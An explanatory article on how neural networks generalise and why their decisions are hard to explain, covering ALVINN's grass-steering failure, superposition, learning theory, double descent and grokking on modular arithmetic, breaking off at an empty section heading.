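# How neural networks handle problems they have never met, and why their decisions are hard to explain

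## What a network stores and what counts as explaining a decision

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Programmers supply examples instead of writing its rules, and a training procedure adjusts the connections until the outputs are right. The trained network usually also gives sensible outputs for inputs that were not in the training data. Anyone with access to the program can read every number in it, but its makers can seldom explain, in terms a person could follow, how it got from a particular input to a particular output.

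Dean Pomerleau ran into this difficulty in 1991 as a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a Scientific American reprint of an October 2016 article, tells the story. Pomerleau was training a network to steer a Humvee by giving it camera images of the road together with his own steering. On each trip he trained it for a few minutes and then let it drive. This went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved to one side, and he had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash. He found the cause only after testing at length how the software responded to different images. The network had been using the roadside grass to judge the road's direction, and the bridge looked different.

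### Units, weights and training

Pomerleau's system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), was tiny by present standards. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version with 960 input units, one for each point of a coarse 30-by-32 camera image. These feed 5 intermediate or "hidden" units, which feed 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, which makes 4,950 connections.

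Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A hidden unit multiplies each of the 960 input values by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple curve that keeps the result, called the unit's activation, within bounds. After training, the activations still change from image to image, but the weights stay fixed and hold everything the network has learned.

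Training starts from weights that give poor answers and improves them by gradient descent. The procedure runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct one, and calculates how steeply the error would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For example, a network with a single weight of 1 receives the input 2 and should output 6. It outputs 2, so the squared error is 16, and the slope of that error with respect to the weight is −16. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope raises the weight to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. The next step raises them to 2.28 and 4.56, and with further steps the weight approaches 3. In a real network, thousands or billions of weights change at once, and every example affects each of them.

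ALVINN needed about fifty rounds of this training on a changing set of 200 images, which took roughly five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour. It could then steer along parts of the road it had never encountered.

It could also fail in the way the Humvee did, and the reason is visible in its weights. Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), examines a network trained on less than two miles of multi-lane highway. Along the whole stretch, grass filled the upper left corner of the picture. More grass in view meant that the vehicle was further left and needed to turn more to the right. The grass predicted the correct steering so well that training gave large weights to the corner pixels, and the network largely ignored the centre and bottom of the image. On a bridge, a concrete barrier takes the place of the grass. On 32 test images with a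 guardrail in that corner, the network's steering error was more than double its average over the full test set of 180 images, and Pomerleau concluded that it would have driven off the road.

He first tried adding random speckle to the training images, but this made the problem worse because it blotted out the thin lane markings and left only the large area of grass visible. He then pasted in or removed whole patches of the image during training, mostly near the edges, to imitate the effect of a passing car or a barrier. After that, the guardrail made no significant difference.

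### Two memories in six units

How can connection strengths settle a case that nobody stored? The smallest clear example is a type of network associated with the physicist John Hopfield, in which every unit connects to every other and each unit is either 1 or −1. Take six units and two patterns to remember:

p1 = (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1)
p2 = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1)

The weights are calculated directly from the two patterns, without gradient descent. The weight between two different units is the product of their values in p1 plus the product of their values in p2. The full weight matrix is therefore the sum of the two patterns' outer products, with the diagonal set to zero because no unit connects to itself.

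| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Unit 4 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 6 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the network is given p1 with its first entry flipped, it starts from (−1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), a pattern it has not stored. Each unit multiplies the other units' values by the weights in its row and adds the results. Unit 1 gets 2×1 + (−2)×(−1) + (−2)×(−1) = 6, and the other five units get 2, 2, −2, −2 and −2. Each unit then takes the sign of its sum, so one update restores p1, which is (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1).

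Each of these weights combines a contribution from p1 with one from p2. The 2 between units 1 and 3 is a 1 from p1 plus a 1 from p2. The 0 between units 1 and 2 is a 1 from p1 cancelled by a −1 from p2, although it looks as if the network learned nothing there. Eight of the fifteen connections are zeros of this kind. Erasing p1 would require changing all fifteen weights. Nobody can recover the patterns with certainty from the table, because storing p1 with all its signs reversed would have produced the same weights.

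The method has limits even at this size. Flipping the second entry of p1 instead of the first produces a pattern that differs from both p1 and p2 by one entry. If the units update one at a time, the memory the network recalls depends on whether unit 2 or unit 5 updates first. If all the units update together, the network flips back and forth without ever settling.

Storage in a driving network or a language model is distributed in the same sense. Each training example affects many weights, and many examples affect the same weight. The article reprinted in Scientific American quotes Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, as saying that the brain stores a phone number similarly, with the first digit probably in a bunch of synapses not far from the other digits. No well-defined string of bits encodes the number.

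### How new is a new case?

Repairing a damaged pattern is a modest form of novelty, because the right answer was already stored. ALVINN went further by computing a steering direction for a road image it had never received, rather than copying the answer to an old one. Giving correct or sensible outputs on inputs outside the training data is called generalisation. Its opposite is memorisation, which means storing particular examples in a way that doesn't help with anything else.

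It helps to sort new cases into three grades by how far they lie from old ones. The closest is a new example of a familiar kind, such as the next half mile of the same road. The second is a new combination of familiar parts. In a small example of this, Pomerleau pasted artificial objects into his training images, never more than one per image, and the networks coped with images that contained several. The furthest is a new kind of task. No ALVINN network could choose a turn at a junction to reach a destination, whatever road it had trained on, and Pomerleau handed such decisions to a separate program with a map.

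The boundaries between these grades are not sharp. Pomerleau reports that no network trained on the narrow one-lane road could drive on the wider two-lane one, even though the task of keeping to the road was the same. He trained another network for the wider road. The bridge removed what the network depended on to steer, though a human driver would consider it the mildest grade, the same highway with a barrier at the side. How new a case is depends on what the network learned from its examples, so an observer who has not looked inside the network can badly misjudge it.

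### Features and superposition

Saying that the network "used the grass" names a feature, which is a pattern of activations that stands for something recognisable. Features would be easiest to read if each unit stood for one of them, because a list of the active units would then show what the network had detected. Pomerleau found something close to this in networks trained on a single-lane road. One hidden unit responded mainly to a road on the left of the picture and pushed the output towards a sharp left turn, but it also responded weakly to a road slightly right of centre. Another responded about equally to a road slightly left and a road slightly right, and pushed the output towards both turns, so its activation alone did not determine which way to steer.

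Some units could be understood only alongside the others in their network. In one network with four hidden units, two worked against the correct steering output for nearly every position of the road. Pomerleau systematically varied the road's position and orientation and measured each unit's contribution to a wrong output as well as to the correct one. He found that the two units were suppressing wrong outputs.

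A network with four hidden units almost has to use each one for several jobs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that much larger networks also have to share units among features, because the world contains far more features worth representing than any network has units. The paper starts from the common observation that units in large language models seldom match a single feature, and many respond to mixtures of unrelated things. It proposes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular combination of many units. Under this proposal, a network can represent more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

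"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that a network can store more features than it has units. It trained small networks to compress five features into two units and then reconstruct them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, in perpendicular directions, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions within each pair. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

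Suppose the five arrows have equal length and stand 72 degrees apart, in the order A to E. If only A is present, a reading along A's own arrow gives 1, along the two neighbouring arrows 0.31, and along the two far ones −0.81. The network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and then turns negative results into zero. This removes the false signal from the neighbours, though it also lowers A's reading to 0.69. Five features can therefore share two units without confusion as long as only one is present at a time. If A and C occur together, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along B, so the output shows B, which is absent, and not A or C, which are present. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 8% of inputs. The gain in capacity can be worth the occasional error when features are this rare, but not when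 they are common.

Adding units quickly increases the number of features a network can store with little interference. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes a partial state, in which features overlap and some are still not represented, from a full state, in which every feature is represented. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the interference between features as distortion that comes with the added capacity.

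These findings are clearest in toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much they carry over to real ones. If they do, reading a network unit by unit is hopeless because the units are the wrong things to read, even in a small network that is fully open to inspection.

### Four things "explain this decision" can mean

People who disagree about whether a network's decisions have explanations are often asking for different kinds of explanation. They ask for at least four kinds, and the six-unit network is simple enough that we can give them all for its decision to turn unit 1 back to 1.

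- A list of every calculation: thirty multiplications, six sums and six signs.
- The route in human terms, meaning the sequence of internal steps that led from this input to this output. Units 3, 4 and 6 were each in the state that goes with a 1 in unit 1, and each pushed it up by 2.
- The inputs or training examples that mattered. Among the inputs it was entries 3, 4 and 6. Among the stored patterns, p1 contributed 5 of the total of 6 and p2 contributed 1.
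- Reasons that justify the result. The damaged pattern differs from p1 in one place and from p2 in three, so p1 is the better guess.

A computer can always print the list of calculations behind a network's decision, whether it has several thousand multiplications, as ALVINN's does for one camera image, or billions, as a large language model's does. Nobody in the debate disputes this, but hardly anybody is satisfied with the list as an explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this as a reversal of ordinary science. A physicist has imperfect measurements and looks for the formal law, whereas someone studying a network starts with the complete formal description, can repeat any experiment exactly and can change any number, but still does not understand how the network works. Opacity here means that a person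 can inspect a system's workings but not follow them.

The dispute is about the other three. Researchers who want the route try to find features and the influences between them, now often by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one input. They then have to assess the proposed route's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches the process that produced the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's weaker standard, behavioural faithfulness, requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network. Their stronger standard, explanatory faithfulness, also requires its intermediate steps to match the network's, layer by layer.

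The bridge shows why the weak standard is not enough. On the training road, "it follows the lane" and "it follows the edge of the grass" predict much the same steering, so a test confined to that road could not have distinguished them, but only one describes what the network was doing. To find out which, Pomerleau changed the images until the two explanations gave different predictions, and he also looked at the weights. Pomerleau's *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* describes a similar case, in which a network was trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other, where the ditch was on the left. An analysis of the hidden units showed that it had only weak detectors for the road and steered mainly by the ditch.

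Identifying the inputs that mattered explains less about a decision than tracing the steps the network took to reach it. For the highway network, "the upper left corner of the image" is a true answer and was useful to the network's maker, but it leaves out what the network did with that corner. Pointing to the training examples, two miles of highway with grass beside it, explains where the behavior came from but also leaves out the steps.

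Justification is different again, because a good justification need not describe how a decision was reached. On an ordinary stretch of highway, the lane markings fully justified ALVINN's steering, though the network hardly used them. Many practical demands for explanation are demands for justification. Scientific American gives the example of banks, which in many countries must by law say why they refused a loan. It also quotes the mathematician Stéphane Mallat on doctors, who will offer some reasons for a diagnosis when asked, though what took them twenty years to learn is not in books. A borrower or a patient may care more about getting reasons that stand up to challenge than about how the lender's software or the doctor reached the decision, but an engineer who has to predict the next swerve needs to know how the network produces its decisions.

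People who want the route also differ in how detailed an account they will accept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation always depends on the concepts its audience already has and on what the audience means to do with it. The explanation "It steers by the grass" was enough for Pomerleau to change the training and fix the fault, but he could not have used it to predict how sharply the vehicle would turn at the next barrier. To guarantee safety, he would have needed something far closer to the full list of calculations. It is not known whether an account of a large network can be both complete and short enough to follow, and some mathematical arguments suggest that it may not be possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the methods networks learn when they generalise, and they add that the search for routes is hopeless if this is false.

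## Mathematical theory of why networks answer new cases correctly

The oldest mathematical work on generalisation is about how often a trained model will be wrong on new cases, and does not cover how the network reaches its answers.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, set the problem out with mangoes at a market in Groningen. A buyer has tasted *n* mangoes and noted the colour and softness of each, along with whether it was good. A model *h* is any rule that sorts every possible combination of colour and softness into good or bad. The theory then needs three quantities:

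- Training error, L_S(h): the fraction of the *n* tasted mangoes that *h* misclassifies.
- True risk, L_D(h): the probability that *h* misclassifies the next mango.
- Generalisation gap: |L_D(h) − L_S(h)|, the difference between them.

The buyer can calculate the training error but not the true risk, which depends on mangoes nobody has tasted. Researchers estimate the true risk with the test error, which they find by counting the errors on labelled examples kept out of training.

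The next mango has a definite probability of being good only if old and new cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. That assumption is reasonable for mangoes from the same stall, but it excludes most of what people mean by novelty. It covers new examples of a familiar kind, but covers new combinations of familiar parts only if the same distribution already produces them. Pomerleau's highway network could have had a tiny true risk on road edged with grass and still have failed at the bridge, because no draw from that stretch of road contains a bridge.

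A model can have a low training error by luck. If 1,024 rules guess at random on ten mangoes, on average one of them gets all ten right. A buyer who picks that rule has a training error of zero but a true risk of one half. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence of low true risk when the learning procedure has more models to choose from. Classical theory measures this range of choice as the capacity of the model class, the set of all models the procedure could return. For two-way sorting, the standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines across the colour–softness square have a VC dimension of 3 because they can split three well-placed mangoes in all eight ways, but no four in all sixteen.

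Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a general guarantee is possible exactly when a class of models has finite capacity. In that case, for any margin ε and any small probability δ, a large enough sample ensures with probability at least 1 − δ that training error and true risk lie within ε of each other for every model in the class at once. This holds for any distribution, and a class of lower capacity needs fewer examples. The theorem limits only the gap between training error and true risk, so a class that is too small can still do badly on both old and new cases. Statisticians therefore looked for a class of intermediate size, or used a large one and added a penalty for complexity, called regularisation.

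### Networks that fit random labels

By this reasoning, large networks should generalise badly, because they often have far more weights than training examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave a random label to every training photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so a network can learn them only by memorising the label of each picture. They trained standard image networks on the random labels and on the true ones, without regularisation.

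| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues did not have to adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and the test error rose steadily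 with the share of random labels.

The small Inception network has a gap of about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones, although the architecture, images and training procedure are the same. Any bound that depends only on those three things must therefore allow for a gap of 90 points, so it can't explain a gap of 14. Rademacher complexity, another classical measure of capacity, is how closely the best function in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1, averaged over many draws. A class that can match them all has the maximum value, 1, which makes the resulting bound trivial.

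Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that ordinary training reached the fits to random labels in the experiment, so the classical account can't be saved by arguing that training reaches only a small part of what an architecture can represent. Regularisation doesn't save it either. The small Inception network had a test accuracy of 85.75% without random cropping of the images or a penalty on large weights, and 89.05% with both. The network also had far more weights than memorising requires. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped as in their experiment, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of what the Inception network had.

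### Exact fits and double descent

In statistics, fitting the training data exactly is called interpolation. Interpolation is benign when the model still performs well on new cases. Benign interpolation is hardest to reconcile with classical theory when some labels are wrong. Suppose noise in the labels means that even the best possible model would be wrong on 10% of new cases. A model with zero training error then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its error on new cases, however much data it trains on. No bound on this gap that shrinks towards zero as the data grow can therefore apply to the model.

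In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues increased the capacity of several kinds of model (experiments reviewed by Sterkenburg and colleagues). The test error first fell and then rose, as classical theory suggests, until the models were just large enough to fit every training example. Beyond that size it fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces reports of it back to 1989 and reproduces it in a linear model. Critics have argued that the error of several simpler methods follows the classical curve when capacity is measured better, but they did not address deep networks.

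The peak is easiest to understand in a linear model. When the model has just enough weights to fit the data, there is typically only one exact fit, and the training procedure arrives at it even if it swings wildly between the data points. With more weights, there are infinitely many exact fits. All of them have zero training error, so which one the procedure arrives at depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one fit rather than another.

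### A preference for simple solutions

Wilson explains benign interpolation by a "soft" inductive bias. The model class can be any size, provided the procedure favours simple solutions and uses complicated ones only when the data require them. His running example is a polynomial, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, which counts as a linear model because the output is a weighted sum of fixed terms. The procedure minimises the error on the data plus a penalty such as the sum of γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1. The penalty is therefore larger for a weight on a high power of x than for the same weight on a low power.

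A polynomial with powers up to x³ that passes exactly through (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have w₀ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1, and infinitely many polynomials meet these conditions. With γ = 10, the penalty is 10w₁² + 100w₂² + 1,000w₃². It is smallest when w₁, w₂ and w₃ are in the proportions 100 to 10 to 1, which gives roughly 0.90x + 0.09x² + 0.01x³. This curve is close to the straight line y = x, although Wilson's description suggests it would match the line exactly. If all powers were penalized equally, each of the three weights would be one third.

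Both curves fit the two points perfectly, but they differ everywhere else. At x = 0.5, where the straight line gives 0.5, the curve from Wilson's penalty gives 0.47 and the curve from the equal penalty gives 0.29. At x = 2, where the line gives 2, they give 2.23 and 4.67 respectively. If the data include a third point at (2, 4), no straight line fits all three points, and the exact fit with the smallest penalty under Wilson's scheme is roughly 0.31x + 0.54x² + 0.15x³. At x = 1.5 it gives 2.19, close to the 2.25 given by the parabola y = x², which passes through the same points.

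Wilson shows that a 150th-order polynomial with such a penalty describes structured data reasonably well and can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that uses no neural network, reproduces the result of the experiment on partly mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. So a property unique to neural networks can't explain benign interpolation.

A network trained without regularisation has no such penalty, so the preference must come from somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues showed that for linear models, gradient descent starting from zero finds the exact fit whose weights have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). They also found that this norm is a poor predictor of test error. On a set of handwritten digits, an extra image-processing step raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390, while the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

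Wilson doubts that the training procedure matters much, because other researchers got competitive results by drawing weights at random until a set fit the training data. He thinks that in large networks, the weight settings that fit the data and generalise well far outnumber those that fit it and generalise badly. He says it is still an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards simple solutions.

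### Whether simplicity explains the success

Wilson also relies on a theorem that involves the individual model. Before anyone sees the data, every model *h* on a list receives a prior weight P(h), and the weights add up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

true risk ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

If the prior gives more weight to models that compress into smaller files, the bound is tighter for those models. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that fits the data perfectly and compresses to 1,000 bytes has a true risk of at most about 24%. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes can't be compressed that far, because the labels alone take about 166,000 bits. Its bound is above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Unlike the classical bounds, this one distinguishes between the networks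 trained on real and random labels in the random-label experiment. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a real model with millions of weights.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this does not justify the appeal to simplicity. The classical theorem connects generalisation with the capacity of a class of models, and they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model. A model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, since the same model can be short in one encoding and long in another. They argue that bounds like Wilson's are tight only when the models that fit the data are short in the chosen encoding, which depends on the learning problem. In their view, calling the appeal to simplicity "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption look like ordinary good method.

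The bound holds despite the objection. It applies to any encoding fixed in advance and does not require the world to be simple. If a trained network fits its data and compresses well, it will probably have a low true risk on the same distribution. But the objection is correct about why this works. There are at most 2ᵏ descriptions of *k* bits, so a short description places a model in a small set, and a small set is unlikely to contain a model that fits by luck. The same proof would work for an encoding that gave the shortest descriptions to bizarre models.

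The theorem doesn't explain why photographs and sentences should have good solutions that are short in the encodings people use. Wilson answers that networks and naturally occurring data share a bias towards short descriptions, and he cites evidence for this. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of a common type of network suits image classification but not tasks such as learning from tables. They also discuss Batterman and Woodward, who attribute success on images to particular statistical regularities in photographs. If they are right, a theory of networks alone can't fully explain that success, because part of the explanation lies in the photographs.

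### Dense sampling instead of rules

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, also base their explanation on the world, but they emphasise how much of it the training data cover. They use "interpolation" in its other sense, to mean answering a case that lies among known ones. They argue that a network with enough weights and enough examples can do this well without learning any rule behind the data, which they call direct fit.

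Researchers trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave between x = −5 and x = 5. It predicted new points in that range as well as the sine formula did, but its predictions failed outside the range, out to −15 and 15. They then trained the same network on a random curve covering the whole range from −15 to 15. It also predicted new points on that curve accurately, although there was no simple formula to learn.

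Hasson and colleagues use FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015, as their practical example. It converts a photograph of 145,200 numbers into a list of 128. Training moves the lists for photographs of the same person close together and keeps those for different people apart. FaceNet had 140 million weights and trained on 200 million photographs of 8 million people. It generalised to a test set of a million photographs of people absent from its training data, and it scored 95–99% on common benchmarks. Its makers gave it no rules about noses or the distance between eyes. Hasson and colleagues argue that it needs none, because its training data is so dense that almost any new face falls among faces it has already learned to place. They expect the same network to do badly on East Asian faces if its makers leave them out of training, much as people recognise faces from unfamiliar groups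 less well.

Hasson and colleagues also reject the complaint that networks are opaque. They call a network a "glass box" because engineers know its architecture, learning rule and training goal, and can read every weight. In their view, people complain because they expect to find human-readable rules inside. This is a fair account of how a system like FaceNet comes to exist, but it doesn't explain how FaceNet matched two particular photographs.

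### Do new cases lie among the old ones?

Direct fit depends on new cases lying among old ones, but Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that they almost never do. They count a case as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, meaning that it is a weighted average of training cases. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. For points spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball, the number needed before a new point will probably fall inside their hull grows as 2^(d/2)/d. At 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points, and a FaceNet photograph has 145,200 dimensions.

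In high dimensions, new points usually fall outside the convex hull of the old ones, even when both come from the same distribution. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outer 5% of the radius.

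New images can fall outside the hull of the training images in a network's internal representation as well as in pixel space. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on a trained image network whose internal representation has 512 dimensions. With 10 of these dimensions, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30. They conclude that successful networks extrapolate all the time, so falling outside the hull does not indicate that an answer will be wrong.

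Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric argument but measures in a different space. If two training points sit at the ends of an arc, every other point on the arc lies between them along the curve, but none lies on the straight segment joining them, which is their convex hull. Bonnasse-Gahot used a second network to compress the 128 final-layer activations of small image classifiers, and found that 8 numbers, or even 4, preserved the classifiers' accuracy. In this compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training data, but closeness to training examples was a better guide to accuracy than being inside the hull, especially for the best classifiers. These were small networks classifying digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, so the result may not carry over to a large language model.

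The convex-hull argument therefore refutes direct fit only if "among" means inside the hull of the pixels or the raw activations. A weaker version of direct fit is still possible, in which new cases lie near old ones in a space the network has learned to construct, but then most of the explanation has to come from how the network constructs that space. Wilson's example is estimating the angle at which a face is turned. Photographs of two people at the same angle can differ greatly pixel by pixel, yet a network can learn to represent them similarly, and can then predict a 60-degree turn after training only on angles far from 60 degrees. Wilson counts this as extrapolation, though someone measuring distances inside the network might call it interpolation.

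Closeness in a learned space does not show that the network has no rules, because the computation that constructs the space might follow one. The sine experiment shows only that one network failed to learn one rule from a limited range of data. Small networks trained on exact arithmetic provide better evidence on whether networks learn rules. Some of them generalise only long after they have memorised their examples, a delay known as grokking.

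### What an average leaves undecided

All the bounds concern averages over a distribution. A true risk of at most 16.6% means no more than 1,660 expected errors in 10,000 new photographs, but it does not show which photographs the network will get wrong or how it reaches its answers. A network that steers by lane markings and one that steers by grass can have the same training error and compress to the same size, in which case Wilson's theorem gives them the same bound.

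The polynomial example is an exception because it has so few weights that we can calculate why the curve gives 0.47 at x = 0.5 and not 0.29. Linear models also have an exact description, known as the kernel view, in which each prediction is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. For a network with millions of weights, a bound can give reason to trust most of its answers, but the bound is the same whichever features the network used to reach any one of them.

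## Experiments with small networks on tasks whose solution is known

To find out whether a network has learned a rule, researchers often give it a task so small that they can list every possible question and its answer. A common example is addition modulo 113. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such questions. An experimenter can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest, whereas nobody could test a network on every possible road scene or photograph. Mathematicians also know how to solve the task, so the experimenter can compare a known solution with the computation in the network's weights.

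Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, gave their networks each number as a separate abstract symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The networks had to fill in the gaps in a table using only the entries they were given, a task the paper compares to a Sudoku.

### Grokking

One of their tasks was division modulo 97, in which 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. They trained a small transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights on half of the 9,312 possible equations. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and their attention layers let each position in the input draw information from other positions.

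Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered almost all of its training equations correctly, but its accuracy on the half of the equations held out from training was no better than chance. That accuracy hardly improved until about step 100,000, then climbed to nearly perfect around step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this delay grokking. Anyone who had stopped the training at step 10,000 could have concluded that the network was only able to memorise.

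The less of the table a network trains on, the longer the delay before it generalises. On a task about reordering five objects, when the training share was 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% raised the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. With large shares the delay mostly disappeared. The networks never learned some rules. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the examples, even when trained on 95% of the table. Yet they did learn an awkward rule, to divide when y is odd and subtract when y is even. The cubic formula is short when written in algebra, so the networks' failure to learn it fits the objection of Sterkenburg and colleagues that simplicity depends on the language of description.

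Weight decay improved generalisation the most. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which tends to favour simple solutions. Networks trained with it needed less than half as many examples as networks trained with most of the other changes Power and colleagues tried. Grokking does not require weight decay, however, because it also occurred in the million-step run, which had none.

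The delay also occurs outside arithmetic, and even outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Grokking is useful mainly because a network memorises first and generalises later, so researchers can examine the same network before and after the change.

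### The method for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network was computing. Their main example was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 hidden units, with about 227,000 weights in all. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the sums modulo 113 (about 3,830). After about 10,000 passes through these sums, it got nearly all of the other 8,900 or so right. It could not have done this just by learning that 4 + 5 equals 5 + 4, because only about 30% of the unseen sums appeared in the training set in reverse order.

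The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. For a modulus P and a whole number k, which sets how far around the circle each step goes, let w = 2πk/P. The method then has four steps:

1. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the total angle:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
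   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Give every possible answer c the score
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. Repeat this for several values of k, called frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the c with the highest total.

A cosine is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. With a prime modulus such as 113, this happens only when c is the correct remainder.

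Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each number is 51.4 degrees further around the circle than the one before. That puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. The total is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The network works with the cosines and sines, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. Step 2 gives

cos: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22
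sin: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

and these are the cosine and sine of the angle for 2. The scores for the seven possible answers are:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

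With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. With two, the margin is 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. With a single frequency modulo 113, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

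### Testing the reading

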